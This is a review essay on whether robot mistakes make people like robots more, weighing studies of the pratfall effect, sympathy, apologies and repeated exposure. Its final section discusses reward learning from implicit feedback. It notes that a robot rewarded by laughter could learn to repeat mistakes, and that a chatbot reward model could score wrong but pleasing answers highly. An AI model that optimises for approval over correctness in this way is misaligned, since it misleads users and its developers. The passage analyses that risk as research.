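No direct replication of the Salzburg experiment appears to exist. When Amirova and colleagues reviewed ten years of research with the NAO robot in 2021, they cited only the 2017 study for the claim that people like a faulty robot better. Manuel Giuliani, who co-authored that study, later presented six years of his team's research on robot errors, and he too reported only one user study on liking, according to *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*.

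A replication would be fairly easy to organise, since thousands of laboratories and schools already have the robot and the 2017 paper lists every question, task and error. Testing 350 people for about 12 minutes each would take about 70 hours, which several laboratories could share. They could preregister likeability as the one main outcome. With 175 people in each group, the result would be accurate to within about 0.13 points, enough to distinguish a gain of 0.37 from no gain.

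### Errors that spoil the task and errors that don't

Mirnig and colleagues contrast the robot errors in their own study, which were unrelated to any task, with those in the experiment by Ragni and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss why earlier findings differ.

In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017), people worked on a manufacturing task with Baxter, an industrial robot. For one group, the robot left out actions or gave wrong instructions, though people could still finish the product. According to *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, its screen showed a sad face with an explanation each time. Likeability did not change significantly in either group. Judging by the statistics, only about 18 people took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

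The table sorts the experiments by whether the errors harmed the task.

| Study | Error | Harmed the task? | Measure | Result with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirnig and colleagues | Stammering, interrupting, failed grasp | No | Likeability | Rose |
| Tanigo and colleagues | Fumbles during a talk | No, only delayed it | Approachability | Rose |
| Gompei and Umemuro | Slips of the tongue | No | Familiarity | Rose on the second day (weak evidence) |
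| Gompei and Umemuro | Slips of the tongue | No | Sincerity | Fell |
| *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* | Missing actions, wrong instructions | No | Likeability | No significant change |
| Salem and colleagues, Bielefeld | Pointing the wrong way | Yes | Likeability | No significant difference from correct pointing |
| Lee and colleagues | Wrong drink | Yes | Liking | No significant change |
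| *Help, Anyone?* | Malfunction while building | Yes | Likeability | Tended to fall |
| Ragni and colleagues | Wrong answers from a rival | Yes | Enjoyment | Rose |
| Kumar and colleagues, robot arm | Wrong cubes | Yes | Enjoyment | Fell |
| Kumar and colleagues, wheeled robot | Wrong rooms | Slightly | Enjoyment | Fell if polite, unchanged if strict |

The experiments give some support to the idea that harmless errors make a robot more likeable than harmful ones do. Harmless errors made people like the robot more in two experiments and perhaps a third. Errors that harmed the task clearly increased liking only in the experiment where the robot was competing against the person.

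But the experiments also differ in what the researchers measured. The clearest drops were in how much people enjoyed the session. Of the five experiments that asked about liking or likeability, only Mirnig and colleagues' found a significant rise, and none found a clearly significant fall. Part of the apparent difference between harmless and harmful errors may therefore come from comparing how much people liked the robot with how much they enjoyed the session.

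The robots differ too. The studies in Salzburg, Kyoto and Tokyo, where people responded well to at least some harmless errors, used a NAO, a small and rather cute humanoid. The industrial Baxter's errors were also harmless, but they didn't change how much people liked it. Perhaps people forgive a NAO's mistakes more easily.

Whether people can fix the error may also matter. All 38 people in *Help, Anyone?* were willing to help the malfunctioning robot. According to *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, malfunctions that participants could fix themselves did not lower the robot's ratings for likeability or intelligence. The students at Ben-Gurion who received a red cube could only ask for another one.

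The robot's response to its mistake may also matter. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, an apology increased liking. But the same review describes an experiment by Engelhardt and Hansson in which a robot ignored its failure, apologised, or tried to solve the problem with the person's help. The apologetic version scored lowest for likeability. Two studies of the same error could easily disagree if the robot apologised in only one of them.

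To isolate the effect of the kind of error, researchers need to keep the robot and the job the same and change only what goes wrong. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* shows that this is practical, since its participants all watched the same arm attempt the same job. A live version of that experiment would test the explanation if it added a likeability scale and included some errors that ruin the job and some that don't.

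### When the error costs you something

A robot's error can ruin a task without mattering much to the person if the task is only a laboratory exercise. Shanee Honig and Tal Oron-Gilad of Ben-Gurion University raised this problem in their 2018 paper *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, which reviewed 52 studies of how people deal with robot failures. Their warning about trivial errors concerned the studies with favorable results, but they thought most of the others also revealed little about real life, because researchers typically gave people tasks they had no reason to care about. They suggested studying people who have a real stake in whether the robot succeeds.

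Morales and colleagues tried to raise the stakes in an experiment where a robot packing groceries either pushed the bag off the table or threw a potato towards the participant. People trusted the robot less when the risk was higher, though they were still willing to help it. The stakes were still fairly low, because the groceries didn't belong to the participants, the arm moved slowly, and the potato was made of foam.

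Honig and Oron-Gilad then took up their own suggestion. *Is it personal?* (Gideoni, Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2022) reports three experiments in which 132 people sorted laundry with a Sawyer, an industrial robot arm. The researchers projected pictures of a wardrobe and a washing machine onto the walls of a dome and scented the room with fabric softener. The participant folded clean clothes and handed dirty ones to the robot, which sorted them into bins by colour.

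Everyone first did a session without planned failures. The planned failures came in a second session, where each experiment had a comparison group that avoided either the failures or their consequences. The researchers told people at the start that the robot might make mistakes. A similar warning had made people like the robot more in the Carnegie Mellon survey, so this one may have weakened the effect of the failures.

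After the first experiment, the researchers combined likeability and willingness to use the robot again into one score from 1 to 5, because the two were strongly correlated (.73). The table gives the average scores.

| Experiment | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | No planned failure | not measured | 3.79 |
| Damage to property | Robot dropped the laboratory's garment | not measured | 3.86 |
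| Damage to property | Robot dropped the participant's own garment | not measured | 3.45 |
| Financial loss | Failures, nothing to pay | 3.95 | 3.92 |
| Financial loss | Failures, paid 50 shekels | 4.30 | 3.57 |
| Financial loss | Failures, paid 70 shekels | 4.18 | 3.65 |
| Financial loss | Failures, paid 90 shekels | 4.03 | 3.73 |
| Wrong gender | No planned failure | 4.18 | 4.36 |
| Wrong gender | Robot misgendered the experimenter | 4.17 | 4.27 |
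| Wrong gender | Robot misgendered the participant | 4.54 | 4.43 |

In one study of damage to property, 39 students brought five items of clothing from home and mixed them with the laboratory's. The robot then dropped a garment on the floor or, worse, into a rubbish bin. The bin was new and clean, but the students probably couldn't see that from where they stood.

The score was 0.41 points lower when the garment belonged to the student than when it belonged to the laboratory. Gideoni and colleagues say this confirms their hypothesis, and personal relevance was a significant factor in their statistical model. But no two groups differed significantly, and with about 15 people in each group that saw a failure, a gap of 0.41 is only a little more than one standard error.

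The researchers also could not assign people to these two groups at random. Students whose own clothes reached the robot early saw it drop one of their garments, and the rest saw it drop one of the laboratory's. Students who hand over their favourite shirt first may differ from those who keep it back. Only 20 of the 39 participants found the story credible.

**Financial loss.** This experiment is the best test of stakes, because all 40 students went through the same five failures. The robot made a strange noise, slowed down, got stuck, took a roundabout route, and knocked an empty bottle towards the student's feet. Students had received 140 shekels (about $43) to pay for the robot's time, and a timer showed them how long the robot was taking. The robot set the pace, so they all finished in the same price band.

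The ten students who paid nothing liked the robot and wanted to use it almost as much at the end as before (−0.03 points). Among the thirty who paid, the score fell by 0.52 points on average. The difference is a little over two standard errors, which suggests that paying had an effect. But Gideoni and colleagues did not plan this comparison, and their test across all four groups found no significant difference.

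The loss of goodwill also didn't grow steadily with the price. Students who paid 50 shekels lost the most goodwill, and those who paid 90 lost the least of the three paying groups. The researchers suggest that the highest price was so steep that it seemed hopeless, and people stopped caring about it. The group that paid nothing had a charge listed on their price sheet, which the experimenter waived because of problems with the robot. That pleasant surprise could have kept their scores up.

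In Hebrew, the words for "you" and many verb forms depend on the gender of the person addressed. The robot used the wrong gender for some of the 53 students. With others, it used the wrong gender for the experimenter, who had just walked in. The scores barely changed. Most students said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the error, so this experiment doesn't show whether the stakes matter. In Salzburg, by contrast, all 21 people in the error group visibly reacted to the errors or mentioned them later.

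The failures damaged trust more easily than the combined score. On a scale from 5 to 25, trust fell by 4.75 points when the robot dropped the student's own garment and by 3.60 when it dropped the laboratory's. It hardly changed when the robot made no mistake. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that a failure has to matter more to people before it affects how much they like a robot or want to use it.

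They also conclude that a failure generally increases the combined score when it causes no personal loss, but their data don't support this. When the robot dropped the laboratory's garment, the score was 0.07 points higher than in the group with no failure, and the students who had failures without a fee didn't come to like the robot more.

The combined score is a problem because strongly correlated ratings can still respond differently to an error. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, willingness to use the robot again fell while liking did not. If the same was true of the students who paid, their combined score could have dropped only because they were less willing to use the robot again.

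The warning from 2018 therefore still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. The laundry experiments suggest that people are less charmed by errors that cost them money or endanger their clothes. They don't show that such errors make people like a robot less, and their groups were even smaller than those in Salzburg.

A larger version of the financial experiment could settle much of this if it assigned participants at random, did not waive a fee, and scored liking separately from willingness to use the robot. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, plan a related online experiment that varies how serious a warehouse robot's error is and whether the robot apologises with a joke. They expect humour to help after a minor error, and to help less or backfire after a serious one. They plan to measure trust and the intention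 to use the robot again, among other things, but not liking as a separate score.

### The same mistake next week

Most of the people in these experiments met the robot only once. Over repeated meetings, they might find an error less funny or stop minding it. The coffee-making robot in *Signal or 'Noise'* gives some idea of what happens outside the laboratory.

The researchers put a robot arm with a capsule coffee machine in a university hallway, where it ran by itself for six hours a day over about three weeks. People ordered on a touch screen and paid on an honour system. The researchers programmed the robot to make four errors, such as forgetting the capsule or failing to put a cup under the machine, and to correct them so that people still got their drinks. It also made unplanned mistakes, which it didn't correct. In 39 visits, 49 people saw 43 errors.

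People reacted to all but one of the errors. The table compares some of these reactions with what people did during the rest of their visits.

| Reaction | After errors (% of 43 errors) | At other times (% of 39 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |

Smiles and laughter were about equally common in the two columns. The comparison is rough, because a visit lasted more than five minutes and gave people far more time to smile than a single error did. Still, many people smiled at the robot when nothing was wrong, so the smiles in Salzburg are weaker evidence that people enjoyed the errors.

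When people reacted again to the consequences of an uncorrected error, their reactions usually became more explicit, and some tried to work out the cause. In one visit, the robot dropped a capsule on the floor, mimed putting it into the machine, and brewed hot water. The person first said "Oh no", then began to explain what would go wrong next.

Thirteen visits had two to four errors. In nine of these, people stepped in to help, for instance by fetching a cup. In seven they made negative remarks, some of them jeering, and in six they looked at their phones, read the consent form, or walked away. The researchers interpret this as declining trust and interest. Helping is harder to classify, because people help a robot out of fondness or just to get their coffee.

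In Salzburg, however, the robot made eight errors in about 12 minutes, and people reacted to errors more often than in the team's earlier videos, which showed reactions in only about half of the interactions. Mirnig and colleagues think that people started to expect more errors after the first one and so responded more. Twelve minutes may also be too short for anyone to get bored, and a participant in an experiment can't easily leave.

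There is much less evidence about return visits, because only seven people came back. Most of them stopped filming the robot, which suggests that the novelty had worn off, but they may still have liked it. Anyone who disliked the robot could buy coffee elsewhere, so the seven may have been its most forgiving customers.

The researchers recorded people's behaviour but had no likeability ratings to compare over time. They emailed everyone a survey afterwards, but few replied. The study is therefore good evidence that people's behaviour changes after repeated errors, but weak evidence about whether their liking for the robot does too.

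Groups also talked far more than people on their own, averaging 69 sentences per visit compared with 3, and they often discussed the robot's errors together. The teenagers in *Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild*, who stayed amused through repeated errors, were in groups too. But a friend controlling the robot caused those errors, for example by turning a phone too far and making the robot spin, so the teenagers may have been laughing at the friend. Honig and Oron-Gilad found that most experiments on robot failure involve one person at a time indoors, so they may miss much of the fun of watching a robot fail and the annoyance of living with one that does.

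The order of good and bad performance may matter as much as the number of errors. Gompei and Umemuro found weak evidence that slips of the tongue helped when the robot had made no errors on the first day. But according to *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, Lucas and colleagues found that a robot became less persuasive when its errors came late in a conversation, particularly after it had been doing well. People may like a familiar robot more after a slip and still take its advice less seriously.

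To test how repeated exposure affects liking, researchers could lend people a robot for several weeks, decide at random whose robot makes errors, and ask the same likeability questions every week. They would have to keep asking people who stop using the robot. Otherwise, the average rating could rise just because annoyed users had left.

### Whom researchers ask, and why

The experiments also share gaps, and Muravyov and Cila trace some of them to researchers' two main motives for studying robot failure. Researchers want users to accept robots, which frustrating errors can prevent. They also want to protect the economic benefits of robots, since errors can drive away customers or raise support costs.

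Muravyov and Cila argue that these motives affect which failures get attention. Researchers may overlook a failure if fixing it saves nobody money, and they may favour cheap remedies over better ones. They may also neglect people who never chose to use the robot, such as pedestrians who share a pavement with delivery robots.

A study's methods can also limit whose reactions it measures. Muravyov and Cila cite an experiment on the severity of failures in which van Waveren and colleagues excluded four participants because they couldn't be sure that these participants had noticed the failure. This makes sense if the aim is to measure reactions to an error. But outside the laboratory, some people don't notice errors, and an average that leaves them out will overstate how much errors affect opinions.

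This argument does not explain why some teams found that errors help and others found that they hurt, because teams on both sides share the first motive. Mirnig and colleagues measured likeability partly because it may encourage people to accept the technology. Kumar and colleagues measured enjoyment partly because it indicates whether people will keep using a robot. Muravyov and Cila also interpreted selected papers rather than surveying the whole field, so they can't say how often a motive changed a result.

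They are more convincing about whom the research leaves out. They note that in care homes, staff are often the ones who restart a robot that has stopped responding, explain what happened, and calm upset residents. The staff's patience helps the robot seem acceptable to everyone else, and it takes time that designers rarely count. A care worker who has restarted the same robot every morning for a month might judge its mistakes very differently from a student who met it once, and the likeability experiments have mostly asked students.

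## Whether the pratfall effect explains the liking

Even if some robots do become more likeable when they make mistakes, the pratfall effect may not be the reason. People might like a clumsy robot because it is funny, because they feel sorry for it, or because it apologises nicely.

If the pratfall effect explains the liking, people should like a robot more after a blunder only if they consider it highly able, and they should like a mediocre one less. The blunder should make the able robot more likable by making it seem more human.

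### One robot can't test a prediction about two

An experiment that compares a faulty robot with a flawless one tests only one level of ability, so it can't show whether the effect of a blunder depends on ability.

A study that doesn't check whether people saw the robot as superior can't refute the theory. If people like the faulty robot more, defenders of the theory can say that people saw it as superior, and if people like it less, that they saw it as average. *The Pratfall Effect and Interpersonal Impressions of a Robot that Forgets* (2019) compared a robot that remembered what a person had told it with one that forgot and one that forgot and apologised. The robot that remembered made the best impression. This looks like evidence against the pratfall effect, but the theory would predict the same result if the participants saw the robot as average.

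The pratfall effect probably doesn't explain why people in the Salzburg study liked the faulty robot more. Even the flawless robot scored only 3.23 out of 5 for perceived intelligence, just above the middle of the scale. If that makes the robot more like the average quiz candidate in the 1966 study than the superior one, its errors should have made people like it less.

A proper test needs four groups. Two meet an able robot and two meet a mediocre one, and in each pair only one group sees the robot blunder. The table shows what different explanations predict.

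| Explanation | Effect of a blunder on liking for an able robot | Effect on liking for a mediocre robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pratfall effect | Rises | Falls |
| Errors are funny | Rises | Rises |
| Errors count against a robot | Falls | Falls |
| People enjoy seeing a superior machine fail | Rises | Little change |

The blunder has to be unrelated to the skill on which the two robots differ. If that skill is answering quiz questions, another wrong answer would also change the robot's apparent ability. The Minnesota psychologists avoided this problem by using spilled coffee as the blunder. A robot could answer 92% or 30% of the questions correctly and then knock over a cup. Participants would judge its ability before the blunder, and its likeability and humanlikeness afterwards.

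A hidden operator could make the same robot seem able to some participants and mediocre to others. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, a person controlled the arm in every video, and the researchers did not tell the participants. Recruiting enough people would be harder. If the blunder made people like the able robot modestly more (d = 0.3) and did not change how much they liked the mediocre one, the experiment would need about 350 people in each of the four groups.

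No published study of robots or chatbots appears to have used this design to measure liking. Several have used part of it.

The closest parallel may be a University at Buffalo study described by Manne (2025), in which people used an AI system that made a small or a major mistake. They forgave small mistakes more readily when the researchers had presented the system as highly competent, but this description did not help after a major mistake. The finding about small mistakes resembles the better-supported part of the 1966 result, that a blunder does less harm to someone competent. But the study was about trust, and it gives no evidence that a mistake made anyone think better of the system.

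*Cognitive Trust in HRI* varied a robot's competence but did not add a separate blunder. Law, Følstad and van As also studied trust, giving 251 people three tasks with an online bank's chatbot and varying how humanlike it was and how well it avoided breakdowns in the conversation. Another online experiment, with 228 people, combined a chatbot's typing errors with humanlike behaviour. Both chatbot studies varied how human the chatbot seemed, but the pratfall prediction is about how competent it seems.

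An experiment described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI did vary expected ability. The researchers used different metaphors to introduce a new AI agent to nearly 300 people. Calling it something like a toddler made people rate it as more usable. This suggests that a reputation for ability can make an agent seem less usable, perhaps because people then expect more than it delivers. The experiment did not vary errors, however, so it can't show whether a reputation for ability makes a blunder more endearing.

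### Do errors make a robot seem more human?

Researchers can test the prediction about humanlikeness with a simpler design. The Salzburg result counts against this prediction, because people liked the faulty robot 0.37 points more but rated it 0.36 points less humanlike.

If each extra point of humanlikeness adds half a point of liking, the drop in humanlikeness would have lowered liking by 0.18 points, and something else must have raised it by 0.55 points to produce the observed gain.

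The drop was not statistically significant, so the errors may not have made the robot seem less human. But judging by the p value, the true change probably lies between a loss of about 0.8 points and a gain of about 0.1. Under the same assumption, even a gain of 0.1 would add only 0.05 points of liking, far too little to explain the result.

The Kyoto café talk fits the prediction better, because students found the fumbling presenter more humanlike and more approachable. Rehren and colleagues (2025) also found partial support for the prediction. In their study, 39 participants took part in a quiz in which a robot in a teaching role made errors at one of three rates. A humanlike error rate made the robot seem more human, which in turn increased empathy and sympathy, but it did not make the robot more persuasive. The robot's style of speech, which the researchers also varied, had no significant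 direct effect on any of these measures.

The type of error may explain why this result differs from the one in Salzburg. People often get quiz questions wrong, but they don't normally repeat a sentence six times or get stuck on the word "yellow". A robot that makes the mistakes people make could well seem more human, while one that malfunctions reminds people that it is a machine. The pratfall explanation would then apply only to some kinds of error. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in the robot's role and in how often it failed, and 39 people is a small sample.

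Even if an error makes a robot seem more human, people may not like it more. In *To Err Is Human(-oid)*, Choi, Mattila and Bolton (2021) found that people expected more warmth from humanoid service robots than from other robots. When a robot delivered its service badly, people were more dissatisfied if it was a humanoid than if it was less humanlike, because the humanoid seemed to lack warmth.

Mirnig's remark to Digital Trends about feeling less inferior to technology suggests another explanation. People could feel relieved when a clever machine fails without finding it any more human. According to Inverse, one Salzburg participant liked that the robot didn't make the mistakes look like the participant's. The competition with the robot arm also fits this explanation, since people liked the arm more when it scored less.

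This explanation also predicts that an able robot gains more from a blunder than a mediocre one, because an able robot threatens people's pride more. The results for the able robot in the four-group experiment could therefore match the pratfall effect's prediction without showing the cause. The humanlikeness ratings would help to decide between the two explanations.

### Feeling sorry for the robot

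People might also like a faulty robot out of sympathy. Two preregistered online experiments from Würzburg show that sympathy can increase liking, although the robot in them was attacked and had not made a mistake.

In *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations* (2022), Grundke, Stein and Appel showed people videos of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. In one video, a man with a hockey stick kept pushing a box out of the robot's reach and finally knocked the robot to the floor. In another, the robot put boxes on a shelf and walked about undisturbed. Participants rated how compassionate they felt and how likeable the robot was, both from 1 to 5, using the Godspeed scale for likeability.

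The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference in likeability comes from the difference in empathy. The last row of the table is the likeability difference that remains after subtracting that part.

| Measure | First experiment (559 people) | Second experiment (396 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, robot attacked | 3.45 | 2.55 |
| Empathy, robot left alone | 2.35 | 2.23 |
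| Likeability, robot attacked | 3.84 | 3.42 |
| Likeability, robot left alone | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| Difference in likeability through empathy | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| Remaining difference in likeability | −0.26 | −0.26 |

In both experiments, people felt more empathy for the robot that the man attacked, and more empathy went along with more liking. But something else about the attack made people like the robot less. In the first experiment, empathy outweighed this effect, and people liked the attacked robot slightly more (p = .039). In the second, the attack aroused much less empathy, and people did not like the attacked robot more overall.

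Grundke and colleagues suggest several reasons for the loss. A robot that falls over after one push looks incompetent. This robot also weighs 89 kg and could fall on somebody, and a person has to pick it up afterwards. Many robots that make mistakes would have similar disadvantages, which sympathy for a clumsy robot may have to overcome.

The estimates depend on the assumption that empathy affected how much people liked the robot, and not the reverse. The researchers randomly assigned the videos but could not randomly assign empathy, so some people may have felt sorry for the robot because they already liked it. The researchers also suspect that the attacked robot seemed more human, which would make the pratfall effect a possible explanation again, but they did not measure this.

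People may feel less sympathy for a robot that makes mistakes than for one that a man hits with a stick, because the mistakes are the robot's own and other people often have to put up with them. In *Improving of Robotic Virtual Agent's errors that are accepted by reaction*, Tsumura and Yamada (2023) had 197 people in Japan enter their weekly schedules with the help of a robot-like character on a screen. When people checked the result, the character had swapped their waking times with their sleeping times, Monday with Wednesday, and Thursday with Saturday.

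Empathy for the character fell from 37.81 before the task to 34.83 afterwards, on a scale from 12 to 60. People also became less willing to forgive a mistake after experiencing one (p = .001). The character gestured and commented while half of them typed, and stood still for the rest. People who had the gesturing version thought it expressed more emotion, but they didn't feel significantly more empathy for it.

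Every participant met a character that made mistakes, so the mistakes may not have caused the drop. Tsumura and Yamada acknowledge that the task was tedious and the character silent, either of which could have made people lose interest. They plan to compare the results with a version that makes no mistakes.

The character also showed no sign of distress about what it had done, whereas the Würzburg video showed a robot struggling and falling. People may need to see a robot in trouble before they feel sorry for it. Some of the errors in Salzburg might have looked like trouble, such as when the robot kept closing its hands on nothing, but Mirnig and colleagues did not ask about sympathy.

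### A robot that seems to be up to something

Bad behaviour may also appeal to people because it is surprising and makes a robot seem to have a mind of its own. The best evidence is a 2010 experiment by Short and colleagues, in which cheating at rock-paper-scissors made people engage more with the robot and attribute more of a mind to it. The robot cheated in two ways, both of which claimed a round it should have lost, but people generally saw only one as deliberate. How people explain odd behaviour therefore matters as well as the behaviour itself.

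Being more engaged with a robot is different from liking it. *Perceived agency of a social norm violating robot* (2020) looked at how people felt about a robot that insulted them, cheated or cursed during a card game. According to *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, the insults and cheating left lasting bad feelings, while people found the cursing amusing. Seeming to have intentions can make a robot more interesting, but people still care whether those intentions are friendly.

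This explanation fits the participants in Bielefeld who called the wrongly gesturing robot "cheeky", and it could fit the Salzburg robot that told people to throw LEGO on the floor. It works much less well for a robot that gets stuck in the middle of a word. People in Salzburg laughed or smiled about equally often after social norm violations and technical failures, so they didn't need to suspect mischief to be amused. But they rated the robot only once, at the end, so we can't tell which kind of error they liked it for.

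### When the robot says sorry, struggles or swears

The experiments that most clearly show how much a robot's recovery from a mistake matters are often cited as evidence that people like robots more when they make mistakes. But most of them don't compare an expressive robot that makes mistakes with an equally expressive one that doesn't.

In *Believing in BERT*, a humanoid robot handed 21 participants polystyrene eggs for an imaginary omelette. Each participant met three versions of the robot and chose one for a job as a kitchen assistant. They also rated their satisfaction and trust from 1 to 5.

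| Robot's manner | Dropped no eggs | Dropped an egg and tried again |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Chosen by 6; satisfaction 2.23; trust 2.57 | Chosen by nobody; satisfaction 2.00; trust 2.00 |
| Talked, apologised and looked sad | Not tested | Chosen by 15; satisfaction 2.76; trust 2.66 |

The popular result comes from comparing a silent robot that dropped nothing with an expressive robot that dropped an egg. The two silent robots differed mainly in whether they dropped an egg. Participants trusted the one that did significantly less, and nobody gave it the job. An expressive robot that dropped nothing was not tested, and it might have been preferred to all three.

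Sympathy played a part. One participant said, "You couldn't help feeling sympathy when it dropped the egg." At least five people tried to help the robot or save a falling egg, and all of them later chose the expressive version. But the silent robot dropped an egg too, so the sad face and the apology probably mattered more than the drop.

The expressive robot also put people under pressure by asking at the end whether it had got the job. One woman said yes but chose the flawless robot on the questionnaire, and another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" in his notes.

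Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, cite the pratfall effect as a reason a robot that shows its limits may become more likeable. They wrote a program that helps a robot show what it is trying and failing to do. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot's hand has to stay where it is, so the program looks for a way to move other parts of the body as the hand would have moved. The robot keeps hold of the cup and heaves its elbow upwards three times.

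The researchers showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. When the robot strained, 95% of people ranked its true goal first among four possibilities, compared with 60% when it repeated the failed approach. After seeing both versions, people found the straining robot more trustworthy and a better teammate, and they wanted to help it more (p < .0001 for each).

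The experiment shows that a failure people can understand is better than one that puzzles them. The robot failed in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether either failure is better than lifting the cup. Kwon and colleagues asked about trust and teamwork, not liking.

The studies of a swearing robot have the same gap but give a more useful clue about the pratfall effect. The researchers filmed a wheeled robot with an arm as it bumped into a table, knocked over a cup and dropped a pen. They edited the sound so that the robot said nothing, said something mild such as "Oops", or swore. Every version used the same footage, so only the remark could account for a difference between them.

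A sample of 76 students liked the robot most when it made a mild remark, less when it swore, and least when it stayed silent. A sample of 98 adults from the wider US population also liked it most when it made the mild remark, but liked it no more when it swore than when it stayed silent. One expletive with religious overtones put some viewers off. When the researchers left out the videos of the error that expletive accompanied, the students liked the swearing robot as much as the mild one, but the pattern in the adults' ratings did not change.

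In both groups, any remark also made the robot seem more humanlike. The mild remark therefore increased both humanlikeness and liking, as the pratfall explanation predicts a blunder would, but here the remark caused the increase. The researchers used the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale, as Mirnig and colleagues had. A single "Oops" was enough to raise the score, which weakens one possible explanation for the Salzburg result, that the scale is too crude to detect any humanlikeness an error adds.

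The team then had the robot hand out gift bags on a university campus and bump into the table in front of 52 people. When it said nothing, 3 of 18 people laughed, and 4 of the 18 did not realise it had made a mistake. When it said "Oops", 12 of 17 laughed, and when it swore, 13 of 17 did. Ratings of the robot's friendliness did not differ significantly between the three versions (p = .243), though with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

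Jokes seem to work in a similar way. In one study described in *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting*, humour improved people's evaluations of a robot after a minor service failure, compared with a standard response. In another, it reduced the damage to the robot's perceived warmth and competence. Reducing the damage from an error does not mean that people like the robot more than they would have without the error.

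A good recovery can't explain every favourable result. The script for the Salzburg robot's eight errors included no apologies or jokes, but people still liked the robot more. They may have laughed at the errors or enjoyed throwing LEGO, or the result may have been due to chance. The Kyoto presenter did recover from its mistakes, and this recovery could have contributed to its appeal.

Researchers can't completely separate an apology from an error, because a flawless robot has nothing to apologise for. But they can give both robots the same amount to say, for example by having the flawless one say it is pleased that the egg arrived safely. Kumar and colleagues came close to this with their polite robots. People enjoyed those robots less when the robots made errors.

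## What a robot that learns from human reactions may infer from being liked

A robot that learns from people's reactions may learn to repeat a mistake if it treats laughter as praise, whereas a robot that follows a fixed script behaves the same way whether people laugh at its mistakes or walk off.

A robot that learns from human reactions is a reward learner. It infers from those reactions which behaviour people want, then does more of it. Some reward learners use explicit feedback, such as a button that means "good job". Others use implicit feedback, such as smiles, frowns and glances, which people give without intending to instruct. Implicit feedback takes no effort from the person, but the robot has to work out what each reaction means.

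Designers have sometimes decided in advance what people's reactions mean. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) lists a NAO that learned from its teacher's smiles and frowns, and a robot called Reeti whose reward was people's laughter and smiles. Laughter is a sensible reward for a robot that tells jokes, but a robot that hands over cups could earn the same reward by dropping them if people laughed.

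### From a face to a score

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to learn from data what facial reactions mean. They first had 17 people watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care how it did. They knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but not that a machine would learn from them.

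Software then measured the viewers' head movements and facial muscle activity from the videos. The team trained a neural network to use a short stretch of these measurements to estimate which of the three events had just happened. The stretch continued past the event because people often react late.

A taxi that isn't given the values of the three objects can then use the trained network to infer their ranking. There are six possible rankings from best to worst. As a person watches the taxi drive, the program raises the probability of the rankings that fit the person's facial expressions and lowers that of the others. The taxi then drives according to the most probable ranking.

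Even people find it hard to read faces this way. Six of the researchers watched the viewers' faces alongside a version of the game that disguised the objects, and tried to rank the objects. On a scale where 1 is the correct order, −1 is the reverse and guessing averages 0, they scored 0.21 on average. Only one did significantly better than guessing.

The network also ranked the objects better than chance from recordings not used to train it (p = .0024). In a small live test with ten new viewers, the taxi earned more in nine sessions than a taxi driving at random, and in seven its final ranking led to the best driving. The team then applied the network to people watching a robot arm sort rubbish. It ranked eight of the arm's attempts fairly accurately from the viewers' faces (0.70 on the same scale, p = .034).

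The network could transfer to a new task because it received only the viewer's face and no information about what the taxi had done. For the same reason, it could not learn that a smile means satisfaction after a success and amusement after a crash. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can also mean encouragement or frustration.

Paying the viewers may have made their faces easier to interpret. A crash cost them money, so they had less reason to find it funny than people in Salzburg, who lost nothing when the robot failed to grasp an object. A network trained on the paid viewers could misinterpret the faces of people with no money at stake.

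### Brain signals and chat messages

Two papers from 2025 used brain activity instead of faces. In one of them, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere without hitting obstacles. It learned about as well from decoded brain signals as from a detailed, hand-designed reward, and much better than from a reward that came only occasionally.

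*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used brain signals that occur when a person notices an error, recorded from 12 people, with a separate decoder for each person. The signals sped up reinforcement learning for nearly all of them, even where the decoder was only moderately accurate.

A robot might be less likely to mistake an error-related brain signal for liking than a smile, because a person who laughs at a mistake has still noticed it. But people can notice an error without minding it, and few would wear electrodes for an everyday task such as getting coffee.

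Chatbot developers face a similar problem. *WildReward* (2026) uses users' reactions in ordinary conversations to build a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers. Its labelling instructions reserve the top mark for explicit satisfaction. When a reaction is unclear, such as "Okay, next question", the labeller may check the answer itself and mark it up if it is correct and helpful, or down if it is wrong. This helps to distinguish good answers from those that merely please users. But because the check applies only to unclear reactions, a wrong answer could still get a high mark if the user is delighted with it and misses the mistake.

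### Four parts of a reaction

A simple model treats a person's reaction to something a robot did as a sum:

reaction = approval of the act + liking for the robot + amusement or surprise + noise

A robot that learns from human reactions needs a measure of approval, but it observes only the sum of approval, amusement or surprise, and noise. Amusement or surprise depends on how funny or unexpected the robot's act was. Noise covers everything else, such as a smile at a friend's message.

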